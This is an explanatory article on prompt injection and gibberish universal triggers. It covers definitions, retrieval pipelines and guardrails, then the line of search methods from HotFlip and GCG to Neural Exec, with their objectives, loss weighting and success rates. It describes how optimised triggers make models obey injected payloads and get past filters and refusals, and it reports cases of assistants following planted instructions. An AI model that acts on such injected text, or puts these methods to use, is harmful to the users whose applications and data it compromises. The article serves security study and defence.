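# Gibberish universal triggers for prompt injection, and the guardrails of on-device AI

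## What prompt injection is, and what a trigger and a guardrail do

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. The attack makes the model follow an instruction in text that it should have treated as data, such as a web page it was asked only to summarise. The instruction that the attacker wants carried out is called the payload. Attackers often place another string, called the trigger, beside the payload to make the model act on it. Early triggers were plain sentences that people wrote by hand. Neural Exec, a method from 2024, finds triggers by mathematical optimisation, and the results tend to look like gibberish. An attacker can reuse a universal trigger with a new payload, in a new setting, without computing a new string.

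The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts, that he coined it for something Riley Goodside was already discussing in public. He places the flaw in applications, not in language models themselves. His example is a translation app whose entire program is one English sentence asking for a French translation, followed by whatever the user types. A user who asks for a pirate poem in Spanish gets the poem instead of a translation. This is harmless, but developers build assistants that read private email the same way.

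### How instructions and outside text become one sequence

An application of this kind uses a prompt template, a fixed text that describes the task and leaves gaps for outside material. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) calls the fixed parts instruction segments and the inserted parts data segments. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as s‖x, where ‖ means only that the software appends the data x to the instruction s.

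Take an app that summarises web pages, and a page whose author has planted an attack. Once the app has filled in its template, the prompt looks like this:

```
Summarise the following web page in three sentences.
Page: [article text] [trigger] [payload] [trigger] [article text]
```

The software splits this text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. If the developer's text is 15 tokens, the honest article 1,500 and the attacker's insertion 40, the model receives all 1,555 tokens as one sequence. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. The output is a summary if the developer's line governs the prediction, or carries out the payload if the payload governs it. If the app lets the model operate other software, such as an address book or a mail program, the app then acts on that output.

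Programmers solved a similar problem in older software by separating commands from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts today's language models with processors, which can mark regions of memory as not executable. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that such a rule can't be applied inside a language model, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

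Chat models do receive tags that label a passage as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool. But the tags are tokens in the same stream, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that writing style outweighs them. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, using identical text inside different tags so that it could learn only the tags' effect. They then wrapped a short conversation entirely in user tags. The classifier still scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% on average as reasoning, and at only 2% as user text. Those figures come from one conversation on one open model, though the same pattern appeared on the other models they examined.

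Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two kinds of text apart:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x+d), g(s+x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, s the task, d the data and x a probe, a small extra request. The probe is in the data in the first term, where the model should not act on it, and in the instructions in the second. D measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that just joins its two inputs into one text produces the same outputs either way and scores 0.

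Zverev and colleagues check the model's output for a telltale word. One test item asks for the sentiment of a passage about a product launch and slips in a question about the name for a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and still answers 63 of those 90 when they are in the data. It leaves 27 of the 90 unanswered, so its score is 27/90, or 0.3. None of the models tested on the real set of 9,160 items achieved high separation. Careful prompting and further training either made little difference or made the models less useful.

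### Payload, trigger and the way in

A payload can succeed without any trigger. Zverev and colleagues describe an email client that runs on Microsoft's Phi-3 model and has instructions never to act on requests in the emails it summarises. The client still sends a confirmation when a coworker, with no intent to attack, asks for one in a friendly email.

The trigger has two effects on a model that usually keeps to its task. It makes the model treat the payload as an instruction rather than as data, and it overrides the original task, so the summary never appears. Pasquini and colleagues compare this with the exec call in an operating system, which replaces the running program with another. Handwritten triggers use line breaks or rows of separator characters to suggest that the document has ended, a sentence telling the model to disregard what came before, or a fake answer implying that the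 task is already complete. An optimisation method searches for the wording instead. The trigger may come only before the payload or, as in the example above and in Neural Exec, on both sides of it.

An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing it into the application, or indirectly, by putting it in something the application later reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the open page. The sidebar followed instructions that a visitor to the page could not see. The victim is the person who asked for the summary, who has no particular reason to distrust the page. An attacker can also put instructions in an unsolicited email, or in text that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes into a chat.

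Applications rarely give the model a longer document whole. Most applications that handle files or websites use retrieval-augmented generation, which Pasquini and colleagues describe step by step. The software first splits the documents into chunks, often at line or paragraph breaks. A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, picks the k chunks with the closest vectors, and places those chunks in the template beside the question.

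This process makes injection harder. If a 6,000-word document yields 30 chunks of 200 words and k is 3, 27 chunks never reach the model. An injected instruction fails if it is in one of those 27, or if the software splits the trigger from the payload. An attacker can make success more likely by surrounding the insertion with text on a subject users are likely to ask about, and by keeping everything on one line.

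### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection changes the model's task, while jailbreaking overcomes its refusal. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the security organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks, describes an adversary getting around a model's safety behaviour to obtain outputs that the model should withhold. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has jailbroken it. A web page that makes a summariser add an entry to the address book has injected an instruction without breaking any safety rule.

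People distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in different ways. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an exchange where practitioners questioned whether an attack with invisible text counted as prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates the developer's instructions and so takes on their authority.

An attacker needs both an injection and a jailbreak when the payload arrives through outside text and asks for something the model would refuse even its own user. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarize a page that contains instructions to send threats to the user's contacts, the attack has to displace the summary task and then get past the refusal. An attacker may also need both for actions without offensive wording, since MITRE lists tool use among the reasons attackers jailbreak a model.

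### What guardrails check

A guardrail is any layer meant to stop unsafe behaviour. The three usual ones are safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse; an input filter, which inspects text before the model receives it; and an output filter, which inspects the answer before it reaches the user. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking* (2026), from an education company for data professionals, describes the weaknesses of each. Developers update safety training only after a new kind of attack appears. Input filters start an arms race with people who look for ways around them. Output filters handle unfamiliar inputs better, but they add delay and sometimes block harmless answers.

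An injected instruction can pass all of these layers if developers built them to stop harmful content. Suppose the payload in the example is "add this contact". Safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, because users routinely ask for this. An input filter that scans for violence or hate finds neither, and the output filter receives an ordinary request to the address book. The model then adds a stranger's number to the user's contacts, perhaps under the name of a bank, even though every layer worked as its developers intended.

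The same is true of the recruitment tool in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), where an applicant's CV contains a line telling the model to rate that applicant the best. The instruction is illegitimate because of its source, though none of its words are objectionable. Zverev and colleagues argue that this is why training a model to reject harmful prompts does not address the problem.

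A filter can look for injected instructions instead of harmful content. Lists of known phrases do this badly because an attacker can rephrase without limit, as David C warns, and a gibberish trigger need not contain any listed phrase. The filter also has to check the text that carries the attack, and in 2023 Greshake and colleagues observed that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. When a filter does check the attacker's text and would flag it, the attacker has to defeat both the filter and the model. Researchers disclosed an attack of this kind in April 2026 against Apple's on-device model, which runs on the user's own phone or computer.

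### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" covers three claims that people often run together.

| Claim | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Works for any payload | The attacker's instruction | Trigger, surrounding prompt, model |
| Works in any surrounding prompt | The app's task, its template and the text around the insertion | Trigger, payload, model |
| Works on any model | The model | Trigger, payload, surrounding prompt |

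None of these implies another. A trigger that an attacker has tuned to one summariser might carry any payload there and still fail in a translation app. Pasquini and colleagues build the first two claims into their definition. They ask that, for every payload α and every prompt Σ,

G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

where Υ(α) is the payload with the trigger around it and G(·) is the model's output. The left side is what the model produces when the armed payload sits inside somebody else's prompt. The right side is what it produces when it receives the payload alone, as a plain request. The sign ≡ allows for different wording, so long as both outputs achieve what the attacker wanted. The model is fixed throughout, and the third claim, which researchers call transfer, is a separate matter for experiment.

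Writers on jailbreaking use "universal" in another way. Willison (2026) reports a claim by the AI company Anthropic that nobody has found a "universal jailbreak" for its model Claude Mythos, and that one known jailbreak was "narrow". "Universal" there seems to mean that a jailbreak works across a broad range of forbidden requests. He also mentions a well-known 2023 paper whose title uses "universal" and "transferable" as separate words.

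### Success rates and access to the model

Nobody can test every payload in every prompt, so a claim of universality rests on a sample. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the attack achieves its stated goal. Pasquini and colleagues used 100 combinations of prompt and payload that had played no part in the search for the trigger. The rate depends on how the experimenter defines the goal. Counting every output that begins to obey the payload gives a higher rate than counting only the cases where the contact appears in the address book. The average can also hide where a trigger fails, because one with a rate of 80% may fail occasionally in every kind of application or every time in one kind. Even a low rate should give defenders little comfort. Willison argues that a fix that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because attackers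 will look for the remaining 1%.

How an attacker finds a trigger depends on their access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can send queries and see the responses. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's parameters but not its training data. Researchers who study triggers use "white-box" more loosely, to mean access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

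An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the trigger would make the model more likely to carry out the payload. Without the weights, the attacker has to try strings and compare the outputs. Pasquini and colleagues assume white-box access to an openly available model. They drop that assumption only to test transfer, where the attacker computes a trigger on an open-weight model and tries it on one with closed weights.

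## 2018 to 2023: searching for one string that works on every input

Researchers first computed adversarial text against programs much simpler than chatbots, such as those that sort news stories by subject or film reviews into positive and negative. In 2018, HotFlip provided a quick way to find changes to a single text that would mislead a model. In 2019, work on universal adversarial triggers looked for one string that would mislead a model on every text. AutoPrompt used a similar search in 2020 to get useful answers from language models, and in 2023 Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) used one to attack chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Neural Exec builds on GCG.

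### Why text is hard to optimise

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's error would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is no valid token partway between "cat" and "dog".

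The attacker can't test every string either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible triggers of ten tokens. Even replacing one token in a ten-token trigger offers 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 choices, and testing each one requires a forward pass, a full run of the model on the new text.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, reports that it is fairly easy to build attacks by adjusting these numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token, and public chatbots accept only text. An attacker who plants a trigger in a web page or email also has to write it as text, so it must consist of real tokens.

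### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, which appeared at a conference the following year, used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. They represent each character as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the character that is present. Replacing character a with character b turns the 1 at a into a 0 and the 0 at b into a 1. If L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some chosen output, the estimated change is

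ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The first term is the rate at which the loss would change if the entry for b rose slightly above 0. The second is the same rate for a, with a minus sign because that entry falls. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes that the slope at the current text stays the same for the whole swap.

One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give these rates for every character at every position. The attacker then only has to subtract rates and sort the results, so in the example above two passes replace 500,000.

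Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and assigns each to one of four subjects. They looked for swaps that raised the loss on the correct answer, and changed at most 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the articles, they got the classifier to choose a wrong subject with at least 90% confidence. In an article about the centenary of Soweto, changing one letter of "mood" switched the classifier's answer from world news to science and technology. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original articles and 85.7% on the altered ones.

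Swapping whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer as well as the classifier's, so the researchers only allowed substitutes with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules, changing one or two words fooled the classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had originally classified correctly. Each attack also worked on only one text, so the search had to be repeated for every new one.

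### One trigger for a whole dataset

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and added a few tokens to it. They searched for tokens that would have the same effect on any text, which they expressed as

t* = arg min_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here x is an input from the dataset D, t is the trigger, f(t; x) is the model's output when t is placed before x, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. The loss now measures how far the model's output is from ỹ, so the attacker wants it to be low. E averages the loss over the inputs, and arg min selects the trigger with the lowest average.

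Averaging affects which swaps the search accepts. Suppose it compares two swaps on four film reviews. Swap C lowers the loss by 1.2 on the first review but raises it by 0.2 on each of the other three, an average reduction of 0.15. Swap D lowers it by 0.3 on all four. The search accepts D, even though C is far better against the first review. After many such steps, the trigger depends on patterns in the model's behavior across the whole dataset rather than on the details of one text.

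The search starts with a filler word such as "the", repeated to the desired length. At each step, it averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and uses HotFlip's estimate, computed on embeddings, to list promising replacements. It then works through the trigger from left to right, measuring the actual loss for combinations of these replacements and keeping several of the best. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates this way greatly improved the results, an early sign that the estimate alone was a poor guide to the best replacements.

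They first attacked a model that classified film reviews. They excluded words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise have returned insults. Adding one word to the front of each positive review cut the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%.

The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word reduced accuracy from about 89% to almost zero. The most effective word was an ordinary English negative, which made one model label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. That word was the one most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset, so the search had found a shortcut that the model had learned in training.

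A third experiment came closer to separating trigger from payload. The model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer in advance, placed it inside the trigger, and optimised only the tokens around it. The model returned exactly that false answer for 31.6% of "why" questions and for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When they swapped in a different false answer and left the other tokens unchanged, the success rates were between 40.8% and 49.2%, so an attacker could change the content without repeating the search. However, the content was still only a phrase for the model to copy, not an instruction for it to follow.

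The last target was the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. The goal was to make it produce racist text after any user input. With a six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version about three times as large, which was not used in the search.

Universal triggers make attacks easier. Someone with access to a model's weights does the heavy computation once and publishes the string. Anyone can then use it without having the weights or knowing how the search works.

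### AutoPrompt: the same search for a harmless purpose

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) investigated what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in text. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, a blank and a few trigger tokens that were the same for every review. They then read the verdict from the words to which the model gave a high probability of filling the blank.

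RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with tokens found by the search and 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best tokens for RoBERTa were a jumble of unrelated words. A string that looks like gibberish is therefore not necessarily an attack, because the same kind of search produces gibberish when the goal is to classify film reviews more accurately.

The search handles one position in the trigger at a time. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by estimated effect, runs the model with each of the top few, and keeps the best one. GCG kept this combination of a quick estimate and a test on the model itself.

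### How GCG works

Zou and colleagues applied the search to chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The attacker types such a request and adds a suffix, and the search changes only the suffix. The loss is

L = −log p(y* | request, suffix)

where y* is an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that starts its answer this way will usually go on to supply what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix could win a bare "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

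Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and, for every position in the suffix, list the tokens with the best estimated effect.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token swaps from these lists.
3. Run the model on each sampled swap and measure the real loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and start the next round from the new suffix.

AutoPrompt chooses a position before testing any candidates, while GCG compares candidate swaps from all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this small change made a large difference for the same number of forward passes. To make a suffix universal, they summed the gradients and losses over many harmful requests. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

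A toy example shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose the loss is 2.0, so the model gives the target opening a probability of about 13.5%. At one position, the gradient entry is 0.3 for the current token, −0.5 for token A and −0.2 for token B. HotFlip's formula gives −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 for swapping in A, and −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 for B.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Measured change in loss | New loss |
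|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | +0.1 | 2.1 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

A search that relied on the estimate alone would choose A and make the suffix worse. GCG runs the model with both. A raises the loss, so GCG chooses B, and the probability of the target opening rises to about 20%.

The estimate goes wrong because it uses only the slope at the current token's embedding. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make models malfunction, notes that this kind of approximation is most accurate near its starting point. A replacement token may have a very different embedding, and the slope can change direction between the two.

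### How much the gradient contributes

In practice the estimate is often little better than a guess. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their ranking by actual loss and measured an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses such searches to study the inside of language models, found that the gradient's top choices made up a disproportionately large share of the swaps that improved the loss, but the rest of those swaps were spread almost evenly through its ranking.

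GCG works anyway because the gradient only decides which swaps to test. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this to replace the computed gradient with a predicted one, which doesn't have to be exact as long as the final choice depends on the true loss. GCG's drawback is the computation it needs, since it runs a forward pass on every candidate, as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) notes.

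Some experiments leave it unclear whether the gradient is worth computing. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found no significant advantage for GCG over an unguided greedy search with the same starting string, number of steps and number of candidates. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 search methods on four recent open models and gave each the same amount of computation. HotFlip came last, and GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. A related method ranked about 3 with real gradients and about 5 with random numbers in their place, so the gradient did help there.

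White-box access may therefore matter less than GCG's design suggests. An attacker without the weights can still run this kind of search if they can measure the loss, but for that the system must reveal the probabilities of its output tokens as well as the text.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 requests for harmful behaviour. They attacked two open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In one test, the model had to output an exact harmful string, and they computed a new prompt for each string. In another, they optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

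| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama 2 Chat | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix, 100 new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, 100 new requests | Llama 2 Chat | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, the older method was as good as GCG at finding a universal suffix. GCG did better on Llama 2 Chat, where a single suffix it found worked on 84 of 100 requests that were not used in the search.

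Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes on several open models and tried them on commercial ones. They counted a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, and succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that the suffixes worked on the GPT models partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Later researchers have disputed how far such strings transfer between models.

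Success rates for GCG also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In the 2023 tests of harmful requests, an answer counted as a success if it was a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgement. Many later experiments only check that the answer contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used both that check and a stricter one, in which GPT-4o judged whether the answer was actually harmful. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement. On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the rate by GPT-4o's judgement was only 4.0%. Tan and colleagues kept their searches short to save computation, so a longer search might have done better on the larger model.

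### Why the strings look like gibberish

The loss in these objectives depends only on how likely the target output is, not on whether the trigger is readable. The search accepts any token that makes that output more likely, whether it is a word, half a word or a punctuation mark. It also changes one token at a time, without checking whether neighbouring tokens form a phrase. Many triggers seem to work about equally well, since Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different random strings and reached similar losses. Readable English makes up a tiny share of all possible strings, so a search that ignores readability will rarely produce it.

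Researchers attacking classifiers had a reason to restrict the search, as HotFlip did with its near-synonyms, because changing an input's meaning might also change the correct answer. Zou and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise with harmful requests. No added text should make a chatbot give instructions for building a bomb, so a nonsense string that gets them counts as a real failure.

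Even so, GCG's suffixes aren't always entirely gibberish. One contained an English phrase asking the model to repeat the first sentence with the word "Sure", which is close to the target the search was optimising for. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised over several requests and models at once.

An attacker who wants readable triggers has to design the search to favor them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked natural to people and still worked. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty to the 2019 method for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It also restricted the search to common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun. The resulting three-word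 triggers read like normal phrases and reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. However, these phrases were insults, the kind of wording that the 2019 experiment had banned, so the result doesn't show how much making a trigger readable weakens it when it can't just state the opposite opinion.

### What GCG left undone for prompt injection

GCG's suffix is part of the user's own request and only has to stop the model from refusing, whereas an indirect prompt injection has to replace the developer's task with the attacker's. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes across different harmful requests and models, but only in each model's standard chat format, not inside other applications' prompts.

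The target is also wrong for prompt injection, because the attacker needs the model to carry out the payload, whatever it is. A summariser that begins with "Sure, here is a summary of the page" has opened agreeably but ignored the payload.

The search can serve this goal if the attacker changes its target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to inject instructions into agents, applications in which a language model operates other software. On Qwen3-4B, the open model used for the search, the attack succeeded 61.3% of the time with strings optimised for a single task and 47.5% with universal ones. In a test with 20 pairs of tasks, the strings largely failed on models from other families. Two years earlier, Neural Exec had adapted GCG to search for a trigger that would work with any payload in any surrounding prompt.

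## March 2024: how Neural Exec learns a trigger for any instruction

Pasquini and colleagues used most of GCG's token-by-token search to find a single trigger that would make a model carry out any payload placed inside it, in an application whose prompt the attacker has never seen. For this, they needed a target that changes with the payload and a large, varied set of examples to search over.

### What the attacker controls

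The attacker controls the full text of one outside document, such as a web page. They don't know whether the application will summarise the page, translate it or search it for an answer, or how the template will combine it with other text. If the application puts several documents into one prompt, legitimate text may come before the attacker's document, after it or both.

The attacker knows which model the application uses and has white-box access to it. This is realistic when developers build on an open-weight model that anyone can download. The attacker can run the search on their own computer without querying the application, so the developer sees nothing unusual until the document containing the trigger arrives. Pasquini and colleagues designed the method for this kind of indirect attack, but they say the triggers work just as well when the attacker types them into the application directly.

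### The formal goal and the exec call

A Neural Exec trigger has two parts, a prefix before the payload and a suffix after it. Pasquini and colleagues chose this shape as the most general one. The same search could produce a prefix alone, a suffix alone or tokens scattered through the payload. For every payload α and every prompt Σ, they want

G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

so that the model's output on the injected prompt achieves the same thing as its output on the payload alone.

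The right-hand side gives the attacker a target for the search. To get it, they send the payload to their own copy of the model as an ordinary request and save the answer. If the payload is "name five famous paintings", the target is the list of paintings that this model gives when nothing else is in the prompt. The attacker can automate this to collect targets for thousands of payloads without writing any answers by hand.

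Neural Exec is named after the exec system call, which replaces a running program with another. On a Unix-like system, the process keeps its identity and, by default, its open files, so the new program inherits the old one's access. Similarly, when a trigger hijacks an application's model, the software around the model doesn't change, and it still shows the output to the user as a summary or passes it to the mail program. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a 2026 post to which Pasquini contributed, repeats the comparison and describes the trigger as a much stronger version of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The comparison isn't exact, because an exec call either replaces the program or fails, whereas a trigger only changes the probabilities of the next tokens, and a model can end up doing both the attacker's task and the original one.

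The equation limits what a trigger is built to do in two ways. If the model would refuse the payload when its own user asked, then G(α) is a refusal, and refusing the injected prompt satisfies the equation. The search therefore optimizes the trigger to displace the application's task, not to overcome the model's safety training. The equation also fits only payloads that make sense by themselves. If the model receives only "translate the paragraph above into German", for example, it will probably reply that there is no paragraph, and that reply becomes the target. A trigger may still work with payloads that refer to the rest of the prompt, but the search doesn't train it to.

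### Replacing the goal with a probability

The equation is no use to a gradient search as it stands, because an output either matches or it doesn't. Early in the search nearly every trigger fails, and the equation can't show which failures are closest to success. Pasquini and colleagues therefore maximise the probability that the model gives to the target:

E_{α, Σ, g} [ P( G(α) | Σ(g ← Υ(α)) ) ]

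P is the probability of the saved answer when the model receives the injected prompt. The new symbol g is the guide-text, ordinary text around the attack, and g ← Υ(α) means that the payload and its trigger sit somewhere inside that text on the same line. E averages over random choices of payload, prompt and guide-text. If one swap raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the trigger still fails, but the search can measure the improvement.

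Averaging over payloads keeps the trigger from depending on a particular instruction. With a single payload, the search could succeed by filling the trigger with words related to the answer. For "name five famous paintings", tokens about museums and artists might be enough, but they don't help with a payload that asks for a function to convert Roman numerals, where the target is code. The saved answers to thousands of payloads have little in common except that each one answers the text between the prefix and the suffix. A string of about twenty tokens can't hold hints for all those answers, so the trigger can only do well on all of them by making the model act on that text.

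Averaging over prompts makes up for what the attacker doesn't know about the application. A trigger found with one summarisation template might depend on that template's wording, for instance by imitating the label before the summary. That wouldn't help in a prompt that asks for a translation or code documentation.

Because the search averages over guide-texts, the trigger can't depend on the text around it. It has to work whether it interrupts a paragraph about insects or one about railways. The attacker can then choose the guide-text after the search, to suit the page's likely users.

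In practice, Pasquini and colleagues don't average raw probabilities. They add up logarithms, which is the usual way to handle answers of many tokens, because the probability of a long answer is tiny. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.00003. Using logarithms also changes which triggers come out ahead. Here is a toy comparison of two triggers on two payloads:

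| Trigger | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Average probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | −3.51 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

Trigger A has the higher average probability even though it almost never works on the second payload, but Trigger B has the higher average logarithm because a logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. Pasquini and colleagues compute the average logarithm, which penalizes a trigger more heavily for failing completely with some payloads and so suits an attacker who wants a universal trigger.

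Even this version only approximates the attacker's goal. It is based on one exact answer, while ≡ covers any output that does what the attacker wanted. If the model names five famous paintings other than the ones in that answer, the attack has succeeded, but the loss may be high.

### Why the first tokens count most

To compute the loss, the search feeds the model the target answer and measures, at each position, the probability the model assigns to the correct next token given all the correct tokens before it. This method, called teacher forcing, covers the whole answer in one run of the model, but the result can be too optimistic because in a real attack the model must generate the beginning itself. If it opens with "This article describes", it will probably carry on with a summary, even if it would have continued the list of paintings well when given the correct beginning.

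Pasquini and colleagues correct for this by giving early tokens more weight. For a target of n tokens, the loss at position j has the weight

(n − j)²

The formula is a square, although the paper calls it an exponential decay. If positions are counted from zero, the weights for a four-token target are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 30, so the first token has 16/30, or 53%, of the weight. If they are counted from one, the weights are 9, 4, 1 and 0, so the last token doesn't count.

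Suppose two triggers give these probabilities to the correct tokens of a four-token target:

| Trigger | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Unweighted loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 38.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 18.1 |

Without weights, A has the lower loss. But A gives the first token a probability of only 0.1, so the model will usually start with something else and never reach the later tokens, where A does well. With weights, B's loss is clearly lower. Pasquini and colleagues report that the weighting produced more effective triggers in their experiments.

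The choice between square and exponential decay matters more for long answers. With a 100-token target, the square gives the first token about 3% of the weight and the first 50 tokens about 87%. If the weight halved with each token instead, the first ten would carry 99.9%, and the rest of the answer would have almost no effect on the search. The square gives the opening more weight but still favours a trigger that keeps the model on the attacker's task for a few sentences.

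Under this formula, the weights for a 100-token target add up to 338,350 and those for a ten-token target to 385. Pasquini and colleagues describe adding up the weighted losses but don't mention dividing by these totals. If they didn't divide, payloads with long targets would influence the search far more than those with short ones.

### A million prompts and tens of thousands of instructions

A universal trigger needs varied examples, and nobody could write enough of them by hand. Pasquini and colleagues assemble each prompt from parts that they draw at random from separate pools:

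- a type of prompt, which can involve one text, one piece of code, several texts, or a question with several retrieved passages;
- a task that suits the type, such as summarising, translating into French, rewriting in a formal tone or documenting code;
- a system prompt, the general instruction that a developer gives a chat model, if the model's standard format has a place for one;
- a guide-text to surround the attack;
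- honest documents, where the type calls for more than one input.

Ten system prompts, seven tasks and 15,000 guide-texts, for example, could be combined into 1,050,000 prompts. Pasquini and colleagues report about a million combinations from their own pools.

Neural Exec takes its ordinary-language guide-texts from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of paragraphs with questions about them, and its code from a dataset of programming exercises. To imitate an application that has retrieved several pages on one subject, it uses a model to paraphrase the same paragraph up to five times. In one example, the template asks who became director of the CIA in 1950 and supplies three similar passages about the agency during the Korean War. In the middle of the second passage, the payload asks for a safety measure for essential workers on public transport. The search must find a trigger that makes the model answer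 the payload's request instead of the question about the CIA.

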